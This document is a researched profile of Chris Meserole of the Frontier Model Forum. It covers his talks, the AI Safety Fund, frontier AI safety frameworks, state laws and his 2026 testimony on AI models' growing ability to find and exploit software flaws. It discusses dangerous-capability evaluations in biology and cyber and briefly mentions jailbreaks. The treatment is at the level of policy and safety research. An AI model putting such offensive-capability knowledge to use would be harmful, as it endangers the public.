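# Chris Meserole's interviews and public talks on frontier AI safety

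## Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum and his appearances since 2023

Chris Meserole is the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which the largest American AI developers work together on the safety of their most capable systems. He took the post in October 2023, after directing the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he was also a fellow in the Foreign Policy program. His background is in interpretable machine learning, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, and in computational social science. According to the Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, he co-led an international group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism, testified about AI-enabled surveillance and repression, and organised an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security. Much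 of this work concerned the accidental or malicious use of large AI systems, which is close to the Forum's current work.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated entries in the Forum's *Publications*. Those six were still the members in June 2026. The Forum's mandates are to identify best practices and support standards for safety and security, to advance the science behind them, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It focuses on severe risks to the public, especially from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. The Forum does not lobby. Its member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board.

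The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for 2025. Each firm has one seat on the board, and four of the six people in those seats have job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists conditions for joining besides paying fees. A firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and commit money to the Forum for at least three years. Meserole therefore does not have to persuade the companies that fund the Forum that the risks are real. The conditions do not state how dangerous a model must be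 before its release is stopped. Each company sets that threshold in its own frontier AI framework, a type of published risk plan that Meserole discussed in Geneva in July 2025.

### What counts as a frontier model

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

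Under the 12-month rule, a model released in December 2026 has to beat everything that was already in wide use in December 2025, but not a rival's model from the summer of 2026. Several companies can therefore be at the frontier at once, including some that are not in the lead. The Forum says it drew the definition broadly so that more firms could contribute. A model that qualifies this year can also stop qualifying later, once better models have been in wide use for long enough.

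Legislators have mostly chosen a fixed threshold. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining frontier model* that the European Union and some American states define frontier models by the computing power used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. Developers can estimate a model's operation count before training begins, which is useful when legal duties depend on it. The Forum's test requires results from a finished model, but it tracks capability directly, while a compute count tracks it only roughly. So when Meserole talks about "frontier AI", he does not necessarily mean the same models as a statute does.

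### Speaking for six competitors

The Forum is registered as a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business associations. Such associations may lobby, and many do, so the Forum's ban on lobbying is its own choice. In the *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which he submitted to a House subcommittee that June, Meserole wrote that he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and would try to inform the debate. He connected this to his reason for taking the job, which was his belief that as models grew more powerful, the industry would need trusted and credible channels to inform the public and policymakers about capabilities and risks. This implies that a channel that also campaigned for or against particular bills would soon lose that trust.

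In practice, the policy leaves him a fair amount of room. The Frontier Model Forum lists five formal comments to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, on subjects including the security of AI agents and the administration's AI Action Plan. In the testimony, he makes a mild request of government, asking for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust law. Meserole is willing to say what officials should prioritize, but seems to stop short of endorsing or opposing particular measures.

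Meserole also has an obvious reason, though no written policy requires it, to avoid ranking the six rival companies he answers to or saying publicly that one of them released a model too early. His silence about a bill or a company is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks of it. His statements about the risks of frontier models in general are better evidence of his views, particularly when they are inconvenient for the firms that fund him.

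### The appointment and the AI Safety Fund

Meserole made his first statement in the role on 25 October 2023, when the four founding companies jointly announced his appointment. OpenAI published the announcement as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). He said the most powerful models "hold enormous promise for society", but that realising that promise would take a better understanding of how to develop and evaluate them safely. He did not name a particular danger or give any dates.

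The same announcement introduced the AI Safety Fund to address that problem. The fund began with more than $10 million from the four companies and from philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It was to support independent researchers at universities, institutes and startups, mainly to develop new evaluations and methods of red teaming, or structured probing of a system for harmful capabilities or outputs. OpenAI and the other founders presented the fund as partly fulfilling the voluntary commitments they had made at the White House earlier that year, which included a pledge to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems.

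By the end of 2025 the fund had made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first gave $4 million to 12 recipients and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One result is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its 322 questions combine text with original micrographs and photographs, and measure whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. An attacker with access to textbooks might still lack this hands-on knowledge. A second grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, organized by the steps an attacker would have to complete. At the end of 2025 the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

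The fund is less independent of the AI companies than it was in 2023. At first an outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered the grants with advice from a committee of independent experts, AI company staff and experienced grantmakers. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. The Forum's board consists of AI companies, and it now manages the money for research into how to test those companies' models. That does not make the research any worse, and the virology test is available to regulators and academics as well as to the developers.

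Two months after his appointment, Meserole signed the Frontier Model Forum's year-end letter, *Year in Review*. He wrote in general terms that the new capabilities of frontier systems had raised concerns about risks, and that it was important to act now so that developers build models safely. His plans for 2024 were more concrete. He promised a call for grant proposals, papers on AI safety, new member firms and an advisory board of leaders with diverse expertise. The first three followed within months. The Forum lists no announcement of an advisory board, and its account of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives. If the advisory board was never created, the Forum lacks the one standing body that would have given outsiders a role in its direction.

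### Talks and interviews, 2024 and 2025

The organisers' descriptions are the only written record of most of Meserole's public appearances in the next year and a half. They show what the organisers invited him to discuss, but very little about what he said.

On 24 September 2024 he had a 15-minute slot at an event held by BBB National Programs, an American non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry. According to the listing for *AI Frontier Models and Voluntary Safety Standards*, he would cover the Forum's work, the current state of frontier model development and why shared safety practices matter for further progress in AI. The last topic presents safety as a condition of progress, much as his October 2023 statement did, but the wording is the organiser's and no transcript has surfaced.

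The Paris Peace Forum's speaker page, *Chris Meserole*, lists him at a 90-minute round table on 11 November 2024 titled "Trusted AI: First Assessment of Voluntary Corporate Commitments". This subject was potentially more awkward for the Frontier Model Forum's members, because they had offered governments voluntary commitments in 2023 and a first assessment would have to cover whether they had kept them. Here too, only the programme entry has turned up, not a record of what he said.

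In March 2025 Meserole spoke to the Naples Council on World Affairs in Florida and recorded an interview with WGCU, southwest Florida's public radio station. WGCU scheduled a broadcast of the talk for 30 March, two days after the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The talk and interview are probably his longest statements to a general audience from this period, but both are audio without a published transcript. The text accompanying the interview, WGCU's *The challenges of ensuring 'Frontier' AI models are safe & beneficial to humans*, includes some lines about risk, such as that models have done things their creators did not envision. The station's staff wrote those lines as an introduction, so they are not evidence of Meserole's views.

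Two months later he spoke at the ATxSummit in Singapore, held on 28 and 29 May 2025. The only details of his session in Asia Tech x Singapore's *Chris Meserole* are its title, "Innovating Within a Secure, Reliable and Safe AI Landscape", and its starting time.

### After mid-2025

In *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, which the Forum posted in December 2025, Meserole wrote that the pace of AI development "continues to accelerate" and that this would make cooperation among developers even more essential, but he gave no measurement of the pace. Most of the letter lists results: the Forum's part in developing frontier AI frameworks, the information-sharing agreement, and more than $10 million allocated to research through the AI Safety Fund. (The two grant rounds total a little over $9 million; the Forum also funds some researchers directly, which may explain the gap.) Compared with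 the 2023 letter, this one has less about why the work matters and more about what the Forum has produced. That focus is natural for an annual report, but it makes the letter a poor guide to whether his estimate of the danger had changed.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy non-profit, has named him its AI Impact Awardee for Industry. Its undated profile, *Chris Meserole*, describes his current focus as standards and best practices for safety and evaluation, particularly for advanced models "whose capability profile remains unknown". This fits the concern he voiced on his first day, that developers were building systems they could not yet fully assess.

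Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three rivals were using the Forum to exchange information about attempts to copy their models, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Meserole discussed model copying at a congressional hearing two months later. No later interview, podcast or talk has come to light. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented a scheme for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It included supporting statements from executives at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meserole.

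## Geneva, July 2025: why developers should publish their risk plans

On 10 July 2025 Meserole joined a half-hour panel at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. Sasha Rubel, head of public policy for generative AI at Amazon Web Services, moderated. The other speakers were Brian Tse, an AI safety specialist; Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University; Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European Commission; and Udbhav Tiwari, a vice president at the messaging service Signal. Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025) has the earliest full transcript of Meserole speaking as the Forum's director, though the summary above the transcript credits some of his remarks to Tse.

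Rubel asked Meserole which approaches to governance could keep up with the technology. He chose frontier AI frameworks, plans in which developers set out how they will identify, test for and manage the most severe risks of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a larger group of companies, "about 15 or 16" by Meserole's count, promised to write their own. The exact number was sixteen, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

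### Harms that come too fast to fix afterwards

Meserole began by saying that developers can manage some AI risks by adapting methods they already have. Others may appear very quickly and at extreme scale, so that the "harms don't materialize until it's too late to do anything about them". Developers therefore have to identify these risks in advance, "or as far in advance as possible", which he said is the purpose of frontier AI frameworks. He saw growing consensus that developers need to do this in three areas: biological risks, advanced cyber risks, and autonomous research and development (AI systems that can carry out research themselves).

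Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that high-risk industries developed their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents. Older industries had more room for error, but that method fails if the first accident is a catastrophe.

Three weeks before the panel, the Frontier Model Forum had published a longer version of Meserole's argument in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum considers frameworks most useful when a model adds danger beyond what existing tools already allow, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and its effects could be instant or irreversible. Every member firm's framework covered at least two of three broad areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. So the consensus Meserole described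 was real, though the Forum did not claim that every member covered all three.

The argument depends on developers recognising a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, which is easier when someone has already imagined the danger. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined 12 published frameworks and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This is a serious gap in an instrument meant to prevent sudden harms, because a framework that covers only a fixed list of dangers gives no protection against any others.

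Tiwari thought the discussion should pay more attention to present harms. Signal had recently blocked screenshots of its Windows app because Microsoft's Recall feature periodically captured users' screens and let an AI model search the images. Neither regulation nor voluntary efforts had stopped Microsoft from releasing Recall. Tiwari argued that public trust in AI will keep falling if companies neglect "very real harms" like this while worrying about hypothetical ones.

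Recall raised a privacy problem, which Microsoft's framework for catastrophic risks would not have covered. The example shows how little a good framework would reveal about the rest of a company's conduct, but it does not refute Meserole, who had proposed frameworks for only one class of risk.

### How a framework works: an example from the Forum

Meserole did not walk the Geneva audience through a framework. The Frontier Model Forum had published a suitable example two months earlier in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

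The threat is a person or group with little scientific training that wants to make a biological weapon. A model reaches the threshold when it would significantly help them obtain, produce or deploy one, compared with the other resources they could use. Developers then test the model on the steps where these attackers would probably get stuck, such as acquiring materials or working out why a laboratory protocol failed. They can ask biosecurity experts to probe the model, or run an uplift study, which measures how much the model helps non-experts. The Forum advises combining several kinds of evidence because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive.

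If the model crosses the threshold, the developer assesses it further or adds safeguards. In its June report, the Forum describes a second threshold for this stage, which is whether the model, with the safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. If it isn't, the developer may pause.

Most frameworks set their thresholds by capability, as this one does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this a compromise. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a compute count, but less directly than an explicit limit on the probability of disaster. Aviation regulators set such limits for catastrophic failures per flight hour. They have long records of failures to work from, while AI developers have almost none.

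Capability thresholds leave a lot to judgement too. The Forum concedes that developers have not agreed on how much help counts as significant. Its members' thresholds in May 2025 also used different baselines. Anthropic compared its model with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were publicly available. A fixed baseline becomes dated, but a moving one allows what the Forum calls risk creep, in which each new model adds only a little danger to what is already available while the total keeps growing. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions while following their own rules.

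### Formal standards, and faster

Meserole acknowledged that frameworks were in an "emerging experimentation phase" and that companies had published many different types. When Rubel asked what he would scale up, he said he hoped for a push over the next 12 months to standardise frameworks, with global coordination on what a robust one should contain.

He also wanted formal standards to be developed much faster than usual. He compared them with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, which he thought had taken "four or five years" to develop. The official process took a little under three years and four months, from the start of the pre-draft stage on 26 August 2020 to publication on 18 December 2023, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. That is still slow for this field, since a standard that took as long and was published on the day of the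 Geneva panel would have been started in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

Tiwari doubted that even a quickly written standard would be enough. He said companies were deploying AI faster than they could understand it, which made it very hard to conclude that "if we follow process X or standard Y" the risks would be dealt with. The Forum's own list of open questions supports his view. A standard can require a developer to set a threshold, test against it and document the result, but it cannot define significant help before experts agree on what that means. It could still make companies use the same baseline, which would remove one source of confusion.

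In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help write such a standard. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the project, INCITS 594, as a framework covering the whole process of managing frontier AI's unique risks. INCITS is an American standards developer that ANSI accredits. Meserole endorsed the project in the announcement and was due to moderate a session on it in Denver that July, with experts from Microsoft, the US standards agency NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

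So his hope for a push towards standards within 12 months was just about met, though the project is American and he had asked for global coordination. It is too early to say whether the project will be quick. At the pace of ISO/IEC 42001, a project that was recruiting in June 2026 would finish in the autumn of 2029. NIST is trying to shorten the process by writing thorough preliminary drafts before a standards body takes over. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) announced the first of these drafts that July. The draft covers how developers document datasets and models for the public.

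Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, said in February 2026 that 12 companies had safety frameworks, but that these differed in the risks they covered and the practices they recommended (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum had counted the same number in April 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral AI of France and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI among the signatories that had yet to publish a framework.

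### Can the public judge?

Heikkilä argued that trust requires follow-up, because people need to know whether measures have been put into practice, to what extent, and "how effective they are". In his final turn, Meserole returned to trust and called for a global norm that firms building the newest and most powerful models publish a framework for the most extreme risks, followed by "systematic updates on how they're implementing it". The public could then "judge for themselves exactly how trustworthy these products are".

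This meets only part of Heikkilä's test. An update on implementation can show whether a company followed its plan without showing whether the plan made the model any safer. In Meserole's proposal, the company also writes both the plan and the update.

Stelling and colleagues came closest to testing his idea when they tried to judge companies from their published frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

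The bar was high for a practice about two years old, and the researchers scored written commitments rather than conduct, so a low score does not show that a product is unsafe. The vague wording they found is a bigger problem for Meserole's proposal. Most companies used discretionary language about major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. The researchers concluded that this vagueness made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. An ordinary reader has little chance of judging this if specialists who compared 12 frameworks line by line could not.

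Frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy, from 3.0, dated February 2026, to 3.4. Frequent revision makes sense while frameworks are experimental, but anyone checking whether Anthropic kept a promise must first find out which version applied at the time. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions across the industry weakened commitments without a clear justification.

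Tiwari had already said that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its limitations, had become less informative over the previous three to four years. He said this was because the hype around each release gave developers more to lose by admitting faults. He gave no figures. If he is right, the same pressure will probably make the updates that Meserole wants less candid over time.

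Outside review helps more. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, and METR reviewed its section on automated research and development, one of the three areas Meserole had named in Geneva. The review gives readers a second opinion from people who know how to test models, but readers are then relying on METR's judgement rather than their own. Published plans make companies easier to compare and give critics something definite to criticise, but on the evidence so far, they do not let the public judge how trustworthy the products are.

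### From voluntary norm to state law

Two of the panellists doubted that voluntary promises were enough. Tiwari said that in social media and elsewhere "self-regulatory efforts have not really worked in practice", though he did not expect a law to solve everything soon and wanted laws and voluntary efforts to proceed in parallel. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* partly supports him. It found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing their model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model.

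Tse wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, and found it striking that there were "more regulations on the food safety of dumplings". He pointed to China, where developers must register generative AI with the government and pass safety and security assessments before release. He said that deciding what is safe "should not be left to the AI industry alone", and called for an international effort to define unacceptable outcomes, from which developers could derive their thresholds.

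The frameworks contain an argument for Tse's position. According to the Forum's June 2025 report, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each left room to adjust their safeguards if competitors went ahead without similar ones, though OpenAI and Anthropic promised to remain more cautious than those competitors. One careless developer could still lead several others to loosen their commitments. Meserole's global norm would reduce that danger if every developer followed it, but a law can also bind a company that doesn't want to follow the norm.

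California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, less than six months after the panel. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and update them at least once a year, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Meserole's appeal probably had little to do with these laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that stricter state proposals failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. OpenAI has since published a new framework that responds to California's requirements and the EU's code of practice, CIO Dive reported.

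California's law does less to show whether the plans work. Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security if they describe what kind of material they removed, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. An earlier California bill would have required annual independent audits, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final law omits both these and a requirement to disclose testing. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

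Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law, SB 53, produces statements of intent, but that catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Both can be right, since SB 53 is a reasonable start even though it is a weak basis for trust.

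Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois duty to publish a framework also begins only in 2028.

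California may yet go beyond the frameworks Meserole promoted in Geneva, which let each developer decide for itself which risks are intolerable. On 18 November 2026 the state government published recommendations that would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes that the state, not the companies, set the baseline safety standards. California's proposal would take part of the decision about intolerable risks away from developers, as Tse had wanted.

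## Congress, June 2026: whether AI's hacking ability came as a surprise

On 4 June 2026, Meserole testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, chaired the hearing, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois was the senior Democrat. The other witnesses were Sandra Joyce, who leads threat intelligence at Google; Jack Cable, chief executive of the software security company Corridor; and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Hendrix (2026) published a transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

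The hearing took place two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong hacking skills. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software first. OpenAI had since launched GPT-5.5, which was also very good at cyber tasks. Two days before the hearing, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for early government access to such models. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said he was glad that Mythos had "scared at least some people in the administration" into taking AI safety seriously.

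Meserole told the subcommittee that the new models were impressive but not a "sudden or discontinuous jump". He said their ability to find and exploit software flaws was clearly in line with forecasts from over a year earlier. In his closing remarks, he said this was the third time in three or four years that AI had surprised policymakers but not experts. The earlier occasions were "the GPT moment", presumably the release of ChatGPT, and the arrival of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model in early 2025. He wanted the latest surprise to prompt companies and government to share information more closely.

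Meserole gives stronger evidence that progress was continuous than that anyone forecast it, and little evidence about its speed. Progress can be continuous without anyone having forecast it, and even continuous progress that was forecast can be too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

### The forecast he cited

In his written testimony, Meserole relied mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model is given a codebase and has to fix a described problem. In early 2025, a team of researchers predicted that the best scores would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026, Gemini 3.1, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored around 80%. Anthropic then reported 93% for Mythos, a score Meserole described as only slightly above the projection.

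Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made this prediction in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used release dates to project models' Elo ratings, which reflect how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, and then used the ratings to project benchmark scores. They predicted 87% for state-of-the-art agents, whose developers put a lot of work into the prompts, tools and software around the model, and 54% for simple agents. Meserole chose the appropriate figure, since developers normally report scores from well-tuned systems, but he did not mention how heavily the forecast depended on the set-up.

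The step from 80% to 93% is also larger than it looks, because it cut the failure rate by almost two-thirds, from 20% to 7%, within a few months. Over the whole previous year, the leading models had halved their failure rate, from about 40% to 20%. Failure rates can mislead near the top of a test, where a few tasks make a big proportional difference and some of the remaining tasks may be faulty. But the gain was also fast in percentage points, at 13 in a few months compared with 20 over the previous year.

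A test with scores this close to the maximum is poorly suited to detecting a jump in ability, because if the forecast is 87%, even a perfect model can beat it by only 13 points. Later in the same testimony, Meserole warned that many cyber benchmarks were approaching saturation and no longer gave meaningful signals about improvement. SWE-bench Verified has the same problem. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that developers are moving to a harder test, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, because models are close to the maximum score on the old one.

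SWE-bench Verified also measures programming rather than hacking. The two overlap, but *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models good at one were not necessarily good at the other. It tested whether AI agents could reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real software. Models specialised in software engineering succeeded at most 2% of the time, while the best general-purpose models succeeded about 20% of the time.

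Pimpale and colleagues had made a forecast about hacking, which Meserole left out. They predicted how models would score on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". They expected a score of 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December, with a 95% confidence interval for the latter date that began in April. Meserole told the subcommittee that Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task, a result Anthropic reported on 7 April. Models therefore passed 90% at least eight months before the central estimate, at or before the start of the confidence interval.

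Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from letting models use more computation on each answer. It did prove too conservative for hacking. Their paper shows that experts expected rapid improvement, but it does not support Meserole's statement that the new models' hacking ability was "clearly in line" with forecasts.

### Counting the flaws

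Meserole's other evidence was a series of flaws discovered in real software. In the summer of 2024, a team in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used an AI agent to find and patch a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In late spring 2025, CyberGym, from researchers at Berkeley, reported 15 zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. That August, Google said its Big Sleep agent had found about 20. Meserole concluded that the latest models' ability to find serious flaws at scale continued a trend that had lasted nearly two years.

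Cable told the subcommittee that Anthropic had disclosed more than 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos, of which software maintainers had fixed only 6% by 22 May. That total makes the trend look much steeper. The count rose fifteenfold in about nine months from SQLite to the Berkeley study, but about seventy-five-fold in under ten months from Google's 20 to Anthropic's 1,500.

These counts are hard to compare because they depend on how much code people search and how much they spend. In a later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report 34 zero-days, most of them from a scan of 431 open-source projects. They spent a little over $40,000 on model access for their whole evaluation, while Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the effort had grown, though neither sum is the price of finding the flaws in these counts.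 A large enough budget could produce a steep rise in the counts even if the models had barely improved.

Comparisons within a single piece of software are more informative, but their results differ. In written testimony, Cable noted that Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that it credited Mythos with finding, after finding 22 with Opus 4.6. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, found just one new vulnerability with Mythos. They had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find. Cable called the evidence "mixed" on whether each new model would keep uncovering many more flaws.

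### Ahead of the trend

A week after the hearing, the research group Epoch AI published a more systematic test, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separates the two steps an attacker needs to complete, finding a flaw and exploiting it (working out how to use the flaw to crash or take over a system).

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared new models with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. So "on trend" roughly describes GPT-5.5 but not Mythos. Epoch AI's result agrees well with the eight-month error in the Cybench forecast, but the two are not fully independent because the index includes Cybench.

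Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models were saturated, or too easy, which hid much of the difference between them. Some of the comparisons also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. The gap became clear on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. This gives good reason to take Meserole's warning about saturated benchmarks seriously, but also to distrust the benchmark evidence he used to argue that nothing unusual had happened.

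Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was a big advance in finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding them had also surged. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and Epoch AI thought Mythos improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging how serious a flaw was. Meserole's claim of continuity is therefore better supported for discovery, the subject of his series, than for exploitation.

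The British government's AI Security Institute had reached a similar view in April. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Mythos as "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected one.

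Meserole pointed out that by the end of April a version of GPT-5.5 had also solved one of the institute's simulated networks. If a rival could do that within weeks, Mythos was probably not the product of an isolated breakthrough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that the model was no break in the trend given its size and the time that had passed. But he considered the renewed ability to build larger models "effectively a trend break", and thought that hacking ability had now crossed a dangerous threshold. That can happen even when progress is steady, and companies that have to defend their systems against the new model will care more about the threshold than about whether the trend changed.

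How surprising a model looks also depends on which trend it is compared with. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Its tasks mostly involve software. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 197 days over its full record. By November, the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or 110 days, on a new set of harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon grows about tenfold in a year if it doubles every 110 days, but less than fourfold if it doubles every 197 days. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times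 changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves were much less certain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. Much of hacking can also be checked this way, by testing whether an exploit works, so progress there may well have sped up too. If it has, a straight line drawn through 2025 would underestimate later progress. This possibility supports Meserole's argument for continuity, but it makes being "on trend" much less reassuring.

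### Who was surprised

Meserole offered no evidence that experts had foreseen all three moments he listed, though a fellow witness gave him some support on Mythos. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026) states that Google had "long anticipated and prepared for" AI that finds vulnerabilities. Joyce also said that attackers did not need the newest models, because criminals had already used a less advanced one, with specialised software around it, to develop a zero-day exploit.

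Anticipating a capability is easier than predicting when it will arrive, and some experts were surprised by the timing. Ajeya Cotra, who measures AI systems at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote in March that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's highest figure for a public model in November was 27 hours on its harder tasks. Her original forecast may therefore have been quite good, even though progress had surprised her in March.

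Policymakers were less able than AI companies to foresee AI's hacking ability, because companies see the results of their own unreleased models first. Meserole acknowledged that officials' awareness of where cyber capabilities were heading had been "relatively low". The Forum shares some responsibility for this, since keeping policymakers informed is part of its job, and it was founded after ChatGPT came out but before DeepSeek's model and Mythos. Ogles agreed that Congress moves slowly and that communication had to speed up so that each release did not become an emergency.

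### Tests that keep up with the models

Meserole asked for harder evaluations based on what real attackers do, such as finding flaws, exploiting them and keeping access to a network. He also wanted a wider mix of methods, including expert-led exercises and uplift studies.

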